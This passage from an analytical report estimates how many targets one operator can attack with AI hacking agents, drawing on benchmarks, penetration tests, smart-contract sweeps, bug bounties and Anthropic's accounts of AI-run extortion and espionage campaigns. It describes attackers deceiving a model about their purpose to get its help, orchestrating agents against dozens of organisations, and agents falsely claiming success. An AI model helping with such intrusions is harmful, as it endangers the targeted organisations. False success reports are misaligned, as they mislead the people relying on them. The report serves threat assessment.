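None of these scores is per operator. MHBench and AgentCyberRange contain separate organisations, so a tester could in principle give one operator all 40 MHBench networks or all eight AgentCyberRange networks at once. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) notes that multi-host test networks are expensive to build and maintain, and that existing ones are too small and static to support conclusions about large companies.

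### Contests in which agents run at the same time

In attack-and-defence contests, several agents run at once. In the 23 matches in *Cybersecurity AI*, each of two teams had an attacking agent and a defending agent, so four agents worked at the same time. Each team received a copy of the same vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect it and break into the other team's copy. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services running.

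The points are closer to a per-operator result than the other scores are, because they cover everything a team's agents did. But no person divided their attention between the agents, and each team had only one machine to attack. Doubling the number of matches would improve the estimate of how one attacking agent does against one defending agent, but would not show what happens when one operator runs 20 attacking agents.

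The contests are more useful as a warning that success rates on undefended ranges leave out the effect of a defender. Defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 25 of 46 cases, but kept the services fully available in only 11 of those. Attacking agents gained access in 13 of the 46. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so the balance between attack and defense may have changed since. Each side's success will still depend on the other's.

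### Ten attempts are not ten targets

Ten attempts on The Last Ones give only a rough estimate of how reliably a model solves it, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. More attempts would narrow that range, but they would not show how the model would do against a different company.

Suppose a tester picks m networks at random and makes k attempts on each, to estimate the average success rate across all networks of that kind. Then:

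variance of the estimate = V / m + W / (mk)

V is the variance of the true success rate across networks. W is the variance between attempts on the same network, averaged over networks. For a network with success rate p, this variance is p(1 − p). Extra attempts shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at half of all networks and 80% of the time at the other half. V is then 0.09 and W is 0.16. Ten attempts on one network give an estimate of the model's average success rate that is typically off by 33 percentage points. A thousand attempts on that network still leave a typical error of 30 points, because the tester learns only whether that network is easy. Spreading ten attempts across ten networks, one on each, reduces the typical error to 16 points.

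Results vary widely between networks. The best agents took over almost every host that could be taken in some of the eight networks that Liu and colleagues built, but never got past the entry point in others. Success on one range is also weak evidence of success on other kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time it finished a run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges when tested on real software and hardware without planted flaws.

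Repeating an attempt also helps an attacker less than might be expected from the success rate. The percentages that Liu and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 correspond to 13 of 41 tasks solved in an average attempt, and 18 solved at least once in three attempts. Three attempts would have solved about 28 tasks if every task had the same chance of success each time, and 13 if the model always solved the same ones. The actual figure is closer to 13, so success depended more on the task than on luck. An attacker who fails at one organisation may therefore do better to try a different one than to try the same one again.

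Benchmark papers can obscure the fact that only one target is being tested, because "parallel" usually means several copies of a model attempting the same task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on questions the model could answer without tools, and least on tasks where the agent changes a computer environment as it works, such as programming. An intrusion is more like the programming tasks. But even a large gain from parallel attempts would show only that extra copies help with one target.

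Attacking new targets involves work that repeating an attack on the same target does not. An operator has to decide which organisations to try and when to give up on one, and has to notice which of many agents needs help. In a cyber range, the tester has already chosen the target, and the agent works on nothing else.

### The missing operator

Automatic scoring removes another part of the operator's work. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the model in AISI's cyber tests received automatic feedback on whether it had completed the task. AgentCyberRange checks for marker files that an agent can leave only on a host it has entered. These checks keep false claims of success out of the results, but the tests then don't measure the time an operator would spend on such claims in a real campaign.

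Mamun and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of human help. They gave agents two scenarios in one simulated Windows network, with chains of nine and ten tasks, and compared agents that worked alone with agents that followed an expert's plan. Agents with the expert's plan completed more tasks but still failed often.

How much such a plan would raise throughput depends on how often an operator could reuse it. A plan that takes two hours to write adds two hours of intervention time per target if it works at only one company, but just over a minute if it works at 100 companies with similar networks. To tell these cases apart, a test would need to record the expert's time and try the same plan on other networks.

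## Tests across many hosts, websites or contracts

Researchers have rarely tested agents against many real targets. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives two reasons: agents can harm systems people depend on, and real systems keep changing, which makes results hard to compare over time. The few tests with more than one target used a university's network, ten mock websites, thousands of financial programs copied into a simulator, and the websites of companies that invite outsiders to report flaws. These tests show some effects of having many targets that a cyber range cannot, but none recorded enough data to calculate throughput per operator.

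### A university network with 8,000 hosts

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI systems look for weaknesses in the same live network. The network belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets (sections with their own ranges of addresses). Each participant had an account with a student's permissions. The professionals had four days of access and up to 10 hours of active work. The paper lists every finding the professionals and agents submitted and labels each one valid, invalid or a duplicate.

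The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has a lead agent, sub-agents and a separate module that checks their findings. One version used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid (82%), and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 had six valid findings out of 11 and came seventh. Three entries with simpler systems had four valid findings each. Three more systems found nothing, because two refused the task and Incalmo, which had succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, stalled in the early scanning.

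The ranking is a poor guide to how many targets one operator could attack, because the scoring gives points for technical difficulty as well as severity. An attacker with thousands of targets would usually prefer an easy weakness that many of them share. ARTEMIS would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, behind two professionals with 13 each.

Single-target tests gave no reason to expect the gap between ARTEMIS and a simpler system, CyAgent, on the university network. On Cybench, a standard set of single-target hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Each system had only one run, so the true gap could be smaller, and CyAgent stopped after just under two hours.

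ARTEMIS has no limit on how many sub-agents it can start, but it ran at most eight at once and 2.82 on average. That average is within the range of two to four coding agents that developers supervise, though an AI model supervised ARTEMIS's sub-agents. When a scan found something promising, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. This is the paper's clearest example of a gain from parallel work. The overall gain is unknown because the researchers left comparisons between different designs to future work.

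ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 were scored, to match the professionals' time. It made nine valid findings in those 10 hours, or 0.9 an hour, compared with about 1.3 for the two professionals who found the most. OpenAI's Codex had a much higher rate than any of them, making its four valid findings in under 20 minutes, or at least 12 an hour. It then declared itself finished, so its rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in a longer run.

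Findings are also counted differently from hosts. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS reported open file shares on 18 hosts in one submission, which the researchers rejected as a duplicate, while default passwords on two management devices counted as two valid findings. It is therefore unknown how many of the 8,000 hosts ARTEMIS could have taken over, or how many it examined closely.

The checking module was supposed to remove false claims. It checked that each finding was within the rules and new, tried to reproduce it, and sent it back to the lead agent if that failed. Even so, two of the better version's 11 submissions were false, as were four of the GPT-5 version's. ARTEMIS once took a page that loaded normally as proof that a default password had worked, when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also falsely reported access to several systems through a reused password.

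A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time. If all that watching counts as operator time, the fan-out was one. But the watching was a safety measure, and the researchers saw no unsafe or out-of-scope behaviour, so a criminal might have left ARTEMIS alone for most of the run. The paper doesn't report how many minutes of a person's time the work itself needed. The test also left out normal defences, because the IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

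ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses that the professionals had found. The researchers picked four and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint, but only one when told just which host to examine. It probably missed weaknesses because it tended to move on once it had found something else on the same host. The professionals who did best were more likely to stay and get deeper into a system.

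### One named website or ten at once

Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz tested more directly how well agents divide their effort. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten mock websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. In mid to late 2025, the companies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. When the companies gave an agent one specific website, the models solved nine of the ten. When they gave it only the domain that hosted all ten, the models solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

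The agents with the broad scope jumped between websites and tested superficial problems, while a human tester concentrated on the most promising signs. An operator who already has a list of targets could avoid much of this by giving each website to a separate agent, which takes only a simple script. An operator without a list still has to find the targets, and the test doesn't separate the effect of having to find them from the effect of choosing badly among them. The broad scope was also easier than a typical list from the open internet in one respect, because every website in it had a weakness.

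The companies also had an agent investigate how an attacker had got in during a real break-in. They gave it a few web directories to start from. It took about 500 actions over an hour, all within those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched it fail searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that operators could gain a lot by spending a few minutes redirecting a stuck agent, if they notice which agents are stuck.

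Irregular reports costs per success, but not how long the broad runs took or how many websites each run solved. The ratio of 2 to 2.5 is therefore the main result about scale, and it applies to models that several stronger generations have since replaced. Irregular expected better agent designs to reduce the ratio.

### A sweep of 2,849 smart contracts

Among tests with a clear result, the one with the most targets used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%). The models' attacks all ran in simulators, so nobody lost money from them.

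The researchers then tried contracts with no known weakness. They started from everything deployed on one blockchain over six months and narrowed it down:

| Stage | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed between April and October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Use the ERC-20 standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Have verified public source code | 23,500 |
| Have at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 |
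| Exploited by the agents | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt of up to 60 minutes per contract. Both found two new weaknesses, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on the whole list cost $3,476, so the sweep would barely have paid for itself. Four days after the agents found one of the weaknesses, a thief used it.

Two successes in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%. At the benchmark's 51% rate, there would have been about 1,450. The models had fewer attempts in the sweep, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in targets. Every contract in the benchmark had a weakness that somebody had already exploited, while nobody knows how many of the 2,849 were vulnerable. The 0.07% is a fair estimate of an attacker's success rate on that list with those models, but it does not measure how good the models were at breaking into vulnerable contracts.

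Smart contracts are about the easiest case for attacking many targets. The ERC-20 standard gives every token the same basic functions, so one set of tools and instructions works for all of them. The code is public. An agent can practise on a private copy of the blockchain without alerting anyone, and a program can check whether the attack worked by checking whether the agent's balance rose. The attacker doesn't have to log in or cross an internal network, and has the money once the exploit works. An operator would have almost nothing to do for each target. Attacks on company networks have few of these advantages.

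One method can work on different kinds of target. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, found that a single agent workflow could look for weaknesses in Windows drivers, operating system kernels, device firmware and web applications. However, finding a flaw in a program is a different task from breaking into the organisations that run it.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how long the sweep took or how many agents ran at once. If every attempt had lasted the full hour, the sweep would have taken one agent about four months, or a hundred agents about 28 hours. The minimum rate is therefore one success per 1,425 agent-hours, or one every 14 hours with a hundred agents. The actual rate was probably higher, because agents could stop early.

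The number of contracts exploited is also a poor measure of the damage. On one benchmark problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also attacked many other contracts with the same weakness. Pass-or-fail scoring counts one success for each model. Among the 19 recent contracts that at least one model exploited, two accounted for 92% of the money.

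Both weaknesses in the sweep were simple oversights by the developers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) suggests that somewhat newer models were similarly limited to simple weaknesses. On one contract system with three weaknesses, the best of 15 agent set-ups exploited a missing access control but failed at the two that required more complex manipulation. A sweep may therefore mostly find the easiest weaknesses, which may be enough for an attacker with millions of contracts to choose from.

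### XBOW's bug-bounty record

XBOW is a company that sells an AI system for testing websites. In 2025 it entered the system in bug-bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and often pay for valid reports. The programmes ran on a platform called HackerOne. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a total of nearly 1,060 reports and breaks most of them down by outcome:

| Outcome | Reports |
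|---|---|
| Fixed by the company | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| "Informative" (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a decision, companies accepted 433, or 49%. These figures contradict the claim in XBOW's post that the programmes' owners confirmed every submission. Some of the other 51% still described real flaws. Duplicates are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first, and some of the "informative" reports described flaws that a programme's rules excluded. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

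HackerOne co-founder Prins confirms in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW reached the top of the platform's US leaderboard, which ranks by reputation. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins adds that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact, and that XBOW's score reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity.

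HackerOne's annual figures are also consistent with this. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents. Expert Insights' *HackerOne* puts the number of such agents at six, and Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) gives the share of valid reports as 49%. That implies about 1,140 reports from all six, most of which were probably XBOW's. HackerOne holds the records, but it also sells AI tools and so has a commercial interest in the results.

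XBOW's post gives severity ratings for 885 flaws over 90 days, or about ten a day. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this, because XBOW has not published how many websites it tested. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, mentions only "thousands". Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, uses the number of reports as the number of attacks, which leaves out every attack that found nothing.

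Ziegler also writes that there was no human in the loop. That may be true of the search for flaws, but people did other work. Staff helped work out which targets each programme allowed, engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts, and the security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires. If a review took 15 minutes, ten a day would take two and a half hours, so one reviewer could keep up. The rest of the work is harder to assign to one operator because, as Prins told CyberScoop, several people work behind the system.

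Bug bounties also misrepresent how many targets an attacker could reach. XBOW grouped websites that looked alike and concentrated on one from each group, since a flaw in one copy was likely to be in the others. A criminal would want to attack all the copies. One flaw XBOW found, in a program for remote access to company networks, affected more than 2,000 hosts.

The four tests leave different gaps:

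| Test | Targets attempted | Agents at once | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS on the university network | Unknown share of 8,000 hosts | 2.82 on average, 8 at most | Constant watching for safety; time needed for the work unknown |
| Broad scope on mock websites | Up to 10 websites | Unknown | Unknown |
| Smart-contract sweep | 2,849 contracts | Unknown | Unknown |
| XBOW on HackerOne | "Thousands" | Unknown | Review of every report; minutes unknown |

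### False claims on a long list

False claims are a much bigger problem when few targets on a long list are vulnerable. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk by a researcher at XBOW, explains this with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, about 99% of the people who test positive are healthy.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2,849 smart contracts. Suppose only two had a weakness and an agent judged each contract correctly 99% of the time. It would flag both vulnerable contracts and about 28 sound ones. If an operator needed 20 minutes to check each claim, checking all 30 would take ten hours and yield two successes. Adding another 2,849 sound contracts would nearly double the checking time and add no successes. The researchers avoided this work because the simulator checked claims automatically.

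XBOW used a similar solution when it tested thousands of web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It hid secret strings in its copies of the applications and attacked each copy 100 times per type of flaw, for up to four types. An agent proved its claim by producing the string, so extra attempts needed no extra human checking. With checking automated, the backlog moved to a later step. By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding each program's maintainers and sending them the reports.

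An attacker cannot confirm a flaw by hiding a secret string in somebody else's server. Ordinary software can confirm some types of flaw from outside, but others allow only indirect checks, which let more false claims through. The alternative is to have a second agent check the first. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, describes a bug-hunting system in which about 80% of the raw findings were false. A second agent that tried to disprove them brought this down to about 60%. This cut the false claims per real flaw from about 4 to 1.5, but an operator would still spend most of the checking time on mistakes.

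That system also used many of its tokens trying to log in to websites, at one point 80% of them. Attacks on smart contracts do not need this step. PentesterLab also describes a separate comparison of two commercial products, in which the agents generated thousands of emails. An attacker whose agents did that across hundreds of organisations would be easier to notice.

Bug hunters can leave some of the checking to the companies that receive their reports. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and each one needed human attention. Attackers have nobody to check their findings for them, so a bug hunter's output per hour may overstate what an attacker with the same agents could achieve.

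## Campaigns described from AI companies' usage logs

Most tests of hacking agents don't measure how much time the operator spends, but a company that sells access to a model can observe part of it. Its usage logs contain the operator's messages, the agents' actions and the time of each. Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of attacks based on such logs. It gives each group of attackers a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

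### One extortionist and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal (GTG-2002) who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the machines staff use to connect remotely to an internal network. It also helped with break-ins in real time, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much to demand from each victim. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

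Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month, or about one every 1.8 days, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. This is one of the few counts published with both a number of operators and a period. But "potentially affected" is vaguer than "entered" or "controlled", and Anthropic did not publish how many organisations the criminal tried to attack without success. That number can't be worked out from the thousands of endpoints, which are machines scanned rather than organisations attacked.

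The criminal probably attacked the targets more or less one at a time. Anthropic published mock-ups of the agent's working notes, and one includes an instruction to move to the next victim once the current one is finished. Another lists several companies abandoned as targets and a single main target, a government financial institution. Mock-ups are weak evidence, but Anthropic also wrote that November that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this case. The figure of 17 organisations is therefore a rough guide to what one person can do with a fast assistant, but it gives little indication of what parallel agents would add.

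After breaking in, the criminal also had to manage ransom demands. The ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. If every victim received one, the criminal would usually have had one or two deadlines running while attacking the next organisation.

### Roughly 30 targets in parallel

Agents worked on several targets at once in GTG-1002, a September 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

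The operators had built software that started the agents and recorded their progress. When an operator entered a target, agents began to catalogue its systems and look for weaknesses, with a separate context for each target. The saved records let the agents resume work on a target in a later session without an operator having to reconstruct what they had done.

The agents stopped at set points for a human operator to approve the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to spread through the network, and the choice of data to copy out. In a shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic puts the number of these decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign, which here seems to mean per target. Between decisions, the agents worked alone for long stretches. At one technology company, they searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by its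 value to an intelligence service.

Most of the attempted break-ins failed. If the "handful" of confirmed intrusions means three to six, the attackers got into 10% to 20% of their targets. Anthropic has not published how many targets reached the stages between selection and intrusion. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* describes Anthropic as claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that figure is the number of targets.

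Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more details that December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and banned the accounts over the next ten days, so the attackers probably had no more than about 24 days. They used many accounts to run separate instances of the model, which worked on parts of the attacks on different targets.

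### How many targets one operator could have supervised

Two tables in Anthropic's full report compare the agents' working time with the operator's. In the first example, agents worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness at a target, prepare an attack on it, break in and look around. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, agents spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

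Dividing the agents' time by the operator's and adding one gives the fan-out:

| Example | Agents' time | Operator's time | Lowest fan-out | Highest fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 7 | 121 |
| Extracting data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 7 | 73 |

The lowest figures pair the shortest run with the longest review, and the highest pair the longest run with the shortest review. It seems more likely that longer runs produced more to review. Pairing the longest run with the longest review, and the shortest with the shortest, would give a fan-out of 25 to 31 for breaking in and 19 to 25 for extracting data. Each example seems to follow the work on a single target, so these are probably numbers of targets, each with its own group of agents.

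All of these figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that a person responds as soon as the agents stop, but according to CyberScoop's account of the usage logs, the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off. Agents that finished on a Friday evening would have waited until Monday. The tables also cover only review and approval. They leave out the time spent choosing targets and maintaining the software, and may leave out the time spent testing the agents' claims, which were often exaggerated. If testing added 20 minutes to a ten-minute review, the fan-out for breaking in would fall to between 3 and 9.

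The number of targets per operator is unknown because Anthropic has not published the number of operators. One operator would have had all 30 targets, while ten would have averaged three each. Anthropic refers to "operators" in the plural and describes how the agents' notes let one person take over from another. Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security includes a preliminary estimate that the model did the work of "a 10-person team managed by one human operator", which describes the amount of labour rather than the number of people involved.

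One person could have handled all the approvals. If each of the 30 targets had required six 20-minute decisions, approvals would have taken 60 hours, less than half of one person's office hours over 24 days. Approval time probably did not limit the campaign to roughly 30 targets. The group may have wanted only those organisations, or the bans may have come before it could add more.

The number of agent instances is also unknown, though the request rate is a clue. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at its peak, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". If each instance sent a request every ten seconds, which is a guess, two requests per second would mean about 20 instances. Several of those instances could have been working on the same target.

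### Objections to the espionage report

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a UK-based researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that others can use to search their networks for the same attacker. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other AI developers. These organisations could check parts of the account that the public still cannot.

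Critics also pointed out that the only source was a company with something to sell. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* treats the disclosure as advertising for the model's abilities. Anthropic does benefit if people think its models are powerful, but it also reported that most of the intrusions failed and that its model made up results, which a company inflating the case would have had reason to leave out. Graham later repeated the main figures under oath, but neither his testimony nor these admissions are independent confirmation. Security companies have since documented other campaigns that used AI agents, so there is now evidence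 from outside Anthropic that such attacks are possible, though the details of this campaign still come only from Anthropic.

Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often refuses other people, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic says the model complied because the attackers lied to it about the purpose of the work. Outsiders cannot check how often these lies worked, because Anthropic has not published a refusal rate.

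A more important objection for estimating scale is that AI may have added little. Some of the sceptics quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argued that agents do not automate attacks significantly more effectively than tools that have existed for decades. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, similarly wrote in remarks quoted by CyberScoop that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated, how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the results were. The decision points and time tables partly show how often humans intervened. Nothing published shows how reliable the results were, and without the share of claims that were false, nobody can work out how much of the operators' time went on checking them.

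The best-known figure, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, is also ambiguous. In the full report, Anthropic applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human share of "total effort" at 10 to 20%. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham applies it to the campaign's tasks, but in the spoken version he applies it to work that previously required humans. A share of tasks can't be converted into a share of time, because a two-minute approval and a two-hour search could each count as one task.

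If humans accounted for 10 to 20% of the working time on each target, the fan-out would be only 5 to 10. The time tables imply a human share of 1% to 14%. The two ranges are consistent only if reviews usually took close to the maximum time, or if the 10 to 20% includes work that the tables leave out.

Both figures may leave out the operators' largest job. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software around the model was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. That work does not grow with each new target. If it took 300 hours, for example, that would be ten hours per target in a campaign against 30 organisations and one hour per target in a campaign against 300. A group's first campaign may therefore understate how many targets the same people could attack in their second.

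### Counts from the 2026 cases

By September 2026, attackers could download much of that software ready-made. That month, Anthropic reported on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found state groups, criminals and lone individuals working in the same way. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse. None of the hacking cases involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

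Anthropic tried to judge each attacker's uplift, meaning how much more harm the attacker did with AI than without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. Scale and depth correspond roughly to breadth and depth as defined earlier, and throughput combines all three. But the report does not include a baseline, which is needed to measure uplift. One of the criminal groups had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, and its earlier rate of break-ins would have been a natural baseline. The evidence for uplift is mostly Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

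The counts themselves are more useful:

| Campaign | Operators | Targets | Known successes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 (GTG-2002) | One | Unknown | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | One month |
| Espionage, 2025 (GTG-1002) | Several, number unknown | Roughly 30 entities | A "handful" entered | Probably no more than 24 days |
| Political hacking (GTG-50029) | One | 42 entities | At least 14 entered | About a month |
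| Chinese-speaking espionage (GTG-10007) | Several, number unknown | Roughly 50 organisations | Data or access obtained at three | Unknown |
| Attacks on AI companies (GTG-50020) | Unknown | Roughly 30 companies | Unknown | About four days |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | More than one | More than 20 organisations | Email taken from at least eight | Unknown |

The political hacker's campaign provides the best figure for a single operator. In the spring of 2026, this French speaker attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. According to Anthropic, the hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 tracked entities. That is about one every two days, close to the extortionist's rate the year before. The similarity is some evidence that a single operator with agents could manage around 15 organisations a month, even when each intrusion led to theft or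 extortion. But it may be a coincidence, because both counts are minimums and they cover different stages of an attack, "entered" for the hacker and "potentially affected" for the extortionist.

The hacker used more than one method against the 14 targets. The main one, exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the website software WordPress, worked on at least four websites. Others needed separate work, such as finding an exposed search page that gave access to about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. Agents helped with reconnaissance, reading code and checking findings, but Anthropic did not publish how many targets the hacker attacked at once or how long the hacker spent on each. The figures for this case are therefore not enough to support Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the report that individual operators handled "dozens of victims" in parallel.

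The attacks on AI companies were much faster than the 2025 espionage campaign, targeting seven or eight companies a day instead of one or two. After stealing credentials from one AI vendor, a Russian-speaking attacker found an attack path that worked and repeated it against roughly 30 companies in about four days, with small changes for each. Reusing one method probably saved a lot of time per target, but it also made the attacks more likely to succeed or fail together. Anthropic did not publish how many of these companies the attacker broke into. The attacker's main goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

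The Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007) had the longest list of targets, but its members limited their hands-on work to victims in China. Its agents searched for exposed systems around the clock, and each round of findings added new targets to the next. The number of targets can therefore grow without human effort, while the number of deep intrusions still depends on people. The group also ran 13 agents on a schedule with no human involved, but these should not count as attackers because they collected publicly accessible material, such as military websites and contract notices. Anthropic named three organisations where the group obtained data or access, and there may have been more.

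In the Russian espionage case, the total of more than 20 organisations includes targets of planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20. Anthropic's examples of real losses include email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A human chose each target, but automated workflows sent the phishing emails and checked which ones succeeded. The human's role in the phishing was mainly to refine these workflows. As with the software behind the 2025 espionage campaign, that refinement work does not grow in proportion to the number of targets.

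Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) produced larger totals that are harder to interpret. One affiliate obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. The tokens came from a single store of login sessions, so the affiliate did not have to break into each company separately to get them. Anthropic did not report how many of the accounts the affiliate entered. In another case, attackers compromised one software supplier and obtained data from thousands of its customers. The timings of single intrusions are more informative. One attacker went from a developer's stolen token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If every target took that long and needed no human help, ten parallel groups of agents could finish about 80 in a day. But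 this estimate excludes the time needed to obtain a working token, and it is based on one successful attack that Anthropic chose to describe.

People kept control of some decisions in all of these cases. Anthropic found that they remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. It also noted that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. So an operator can attack fewer organisations and still do more damage than one whose agents run unattended.

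### Orchestration in a study of 832 accounts

The campaigns in the table are a few extreme cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the study of 832 banned accounts, gives some idea of how unusual they are. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine), while 69% used it in preparation, to help develop attack tools or other capabilities. Most of the accounts probably bear little resemblance to these campaigns.

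The median account used 16 techniques. The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to risk across the whole study, not just for the 2025 espionage group. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. Guru and colleagues attributed the espionage group's maximum score to its orchestration, the way its software linked the agents' steps into a complete attack.

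That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one case. The risk score is the sum of ratings for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Anthropic knew how the campaign worked when it assigned those ratings, so the high score partly reflects its own judgement that the orchestration was dangerous. A stronger test would check whether accounts with more orchestration broke into more organisations, but Guru and colleagues did not publish a measure of orchestration or the number of targets for each account.

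The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study, which began in March 2025, to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which may have over-represented attackers who used the model heavily. Accounts also do not match operators one to one, because the espionage group used many accounts and several members of a criminal group could share one.

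### What usage logs miss

Logs are good evidence of what an attacker asked for, what the agents did and when. They also record when a human gave an instruction, but not how long the person spent thinking about it. If agents finish at noon and an approval arrives at 12:40, the operator may have spent 40 minutes checking their work, or may have taken a break or worked on another target and then approved it in ten seconds. Even a complete log can therefore give only a rough estimate of intervention time, and Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the minutes in its tables.

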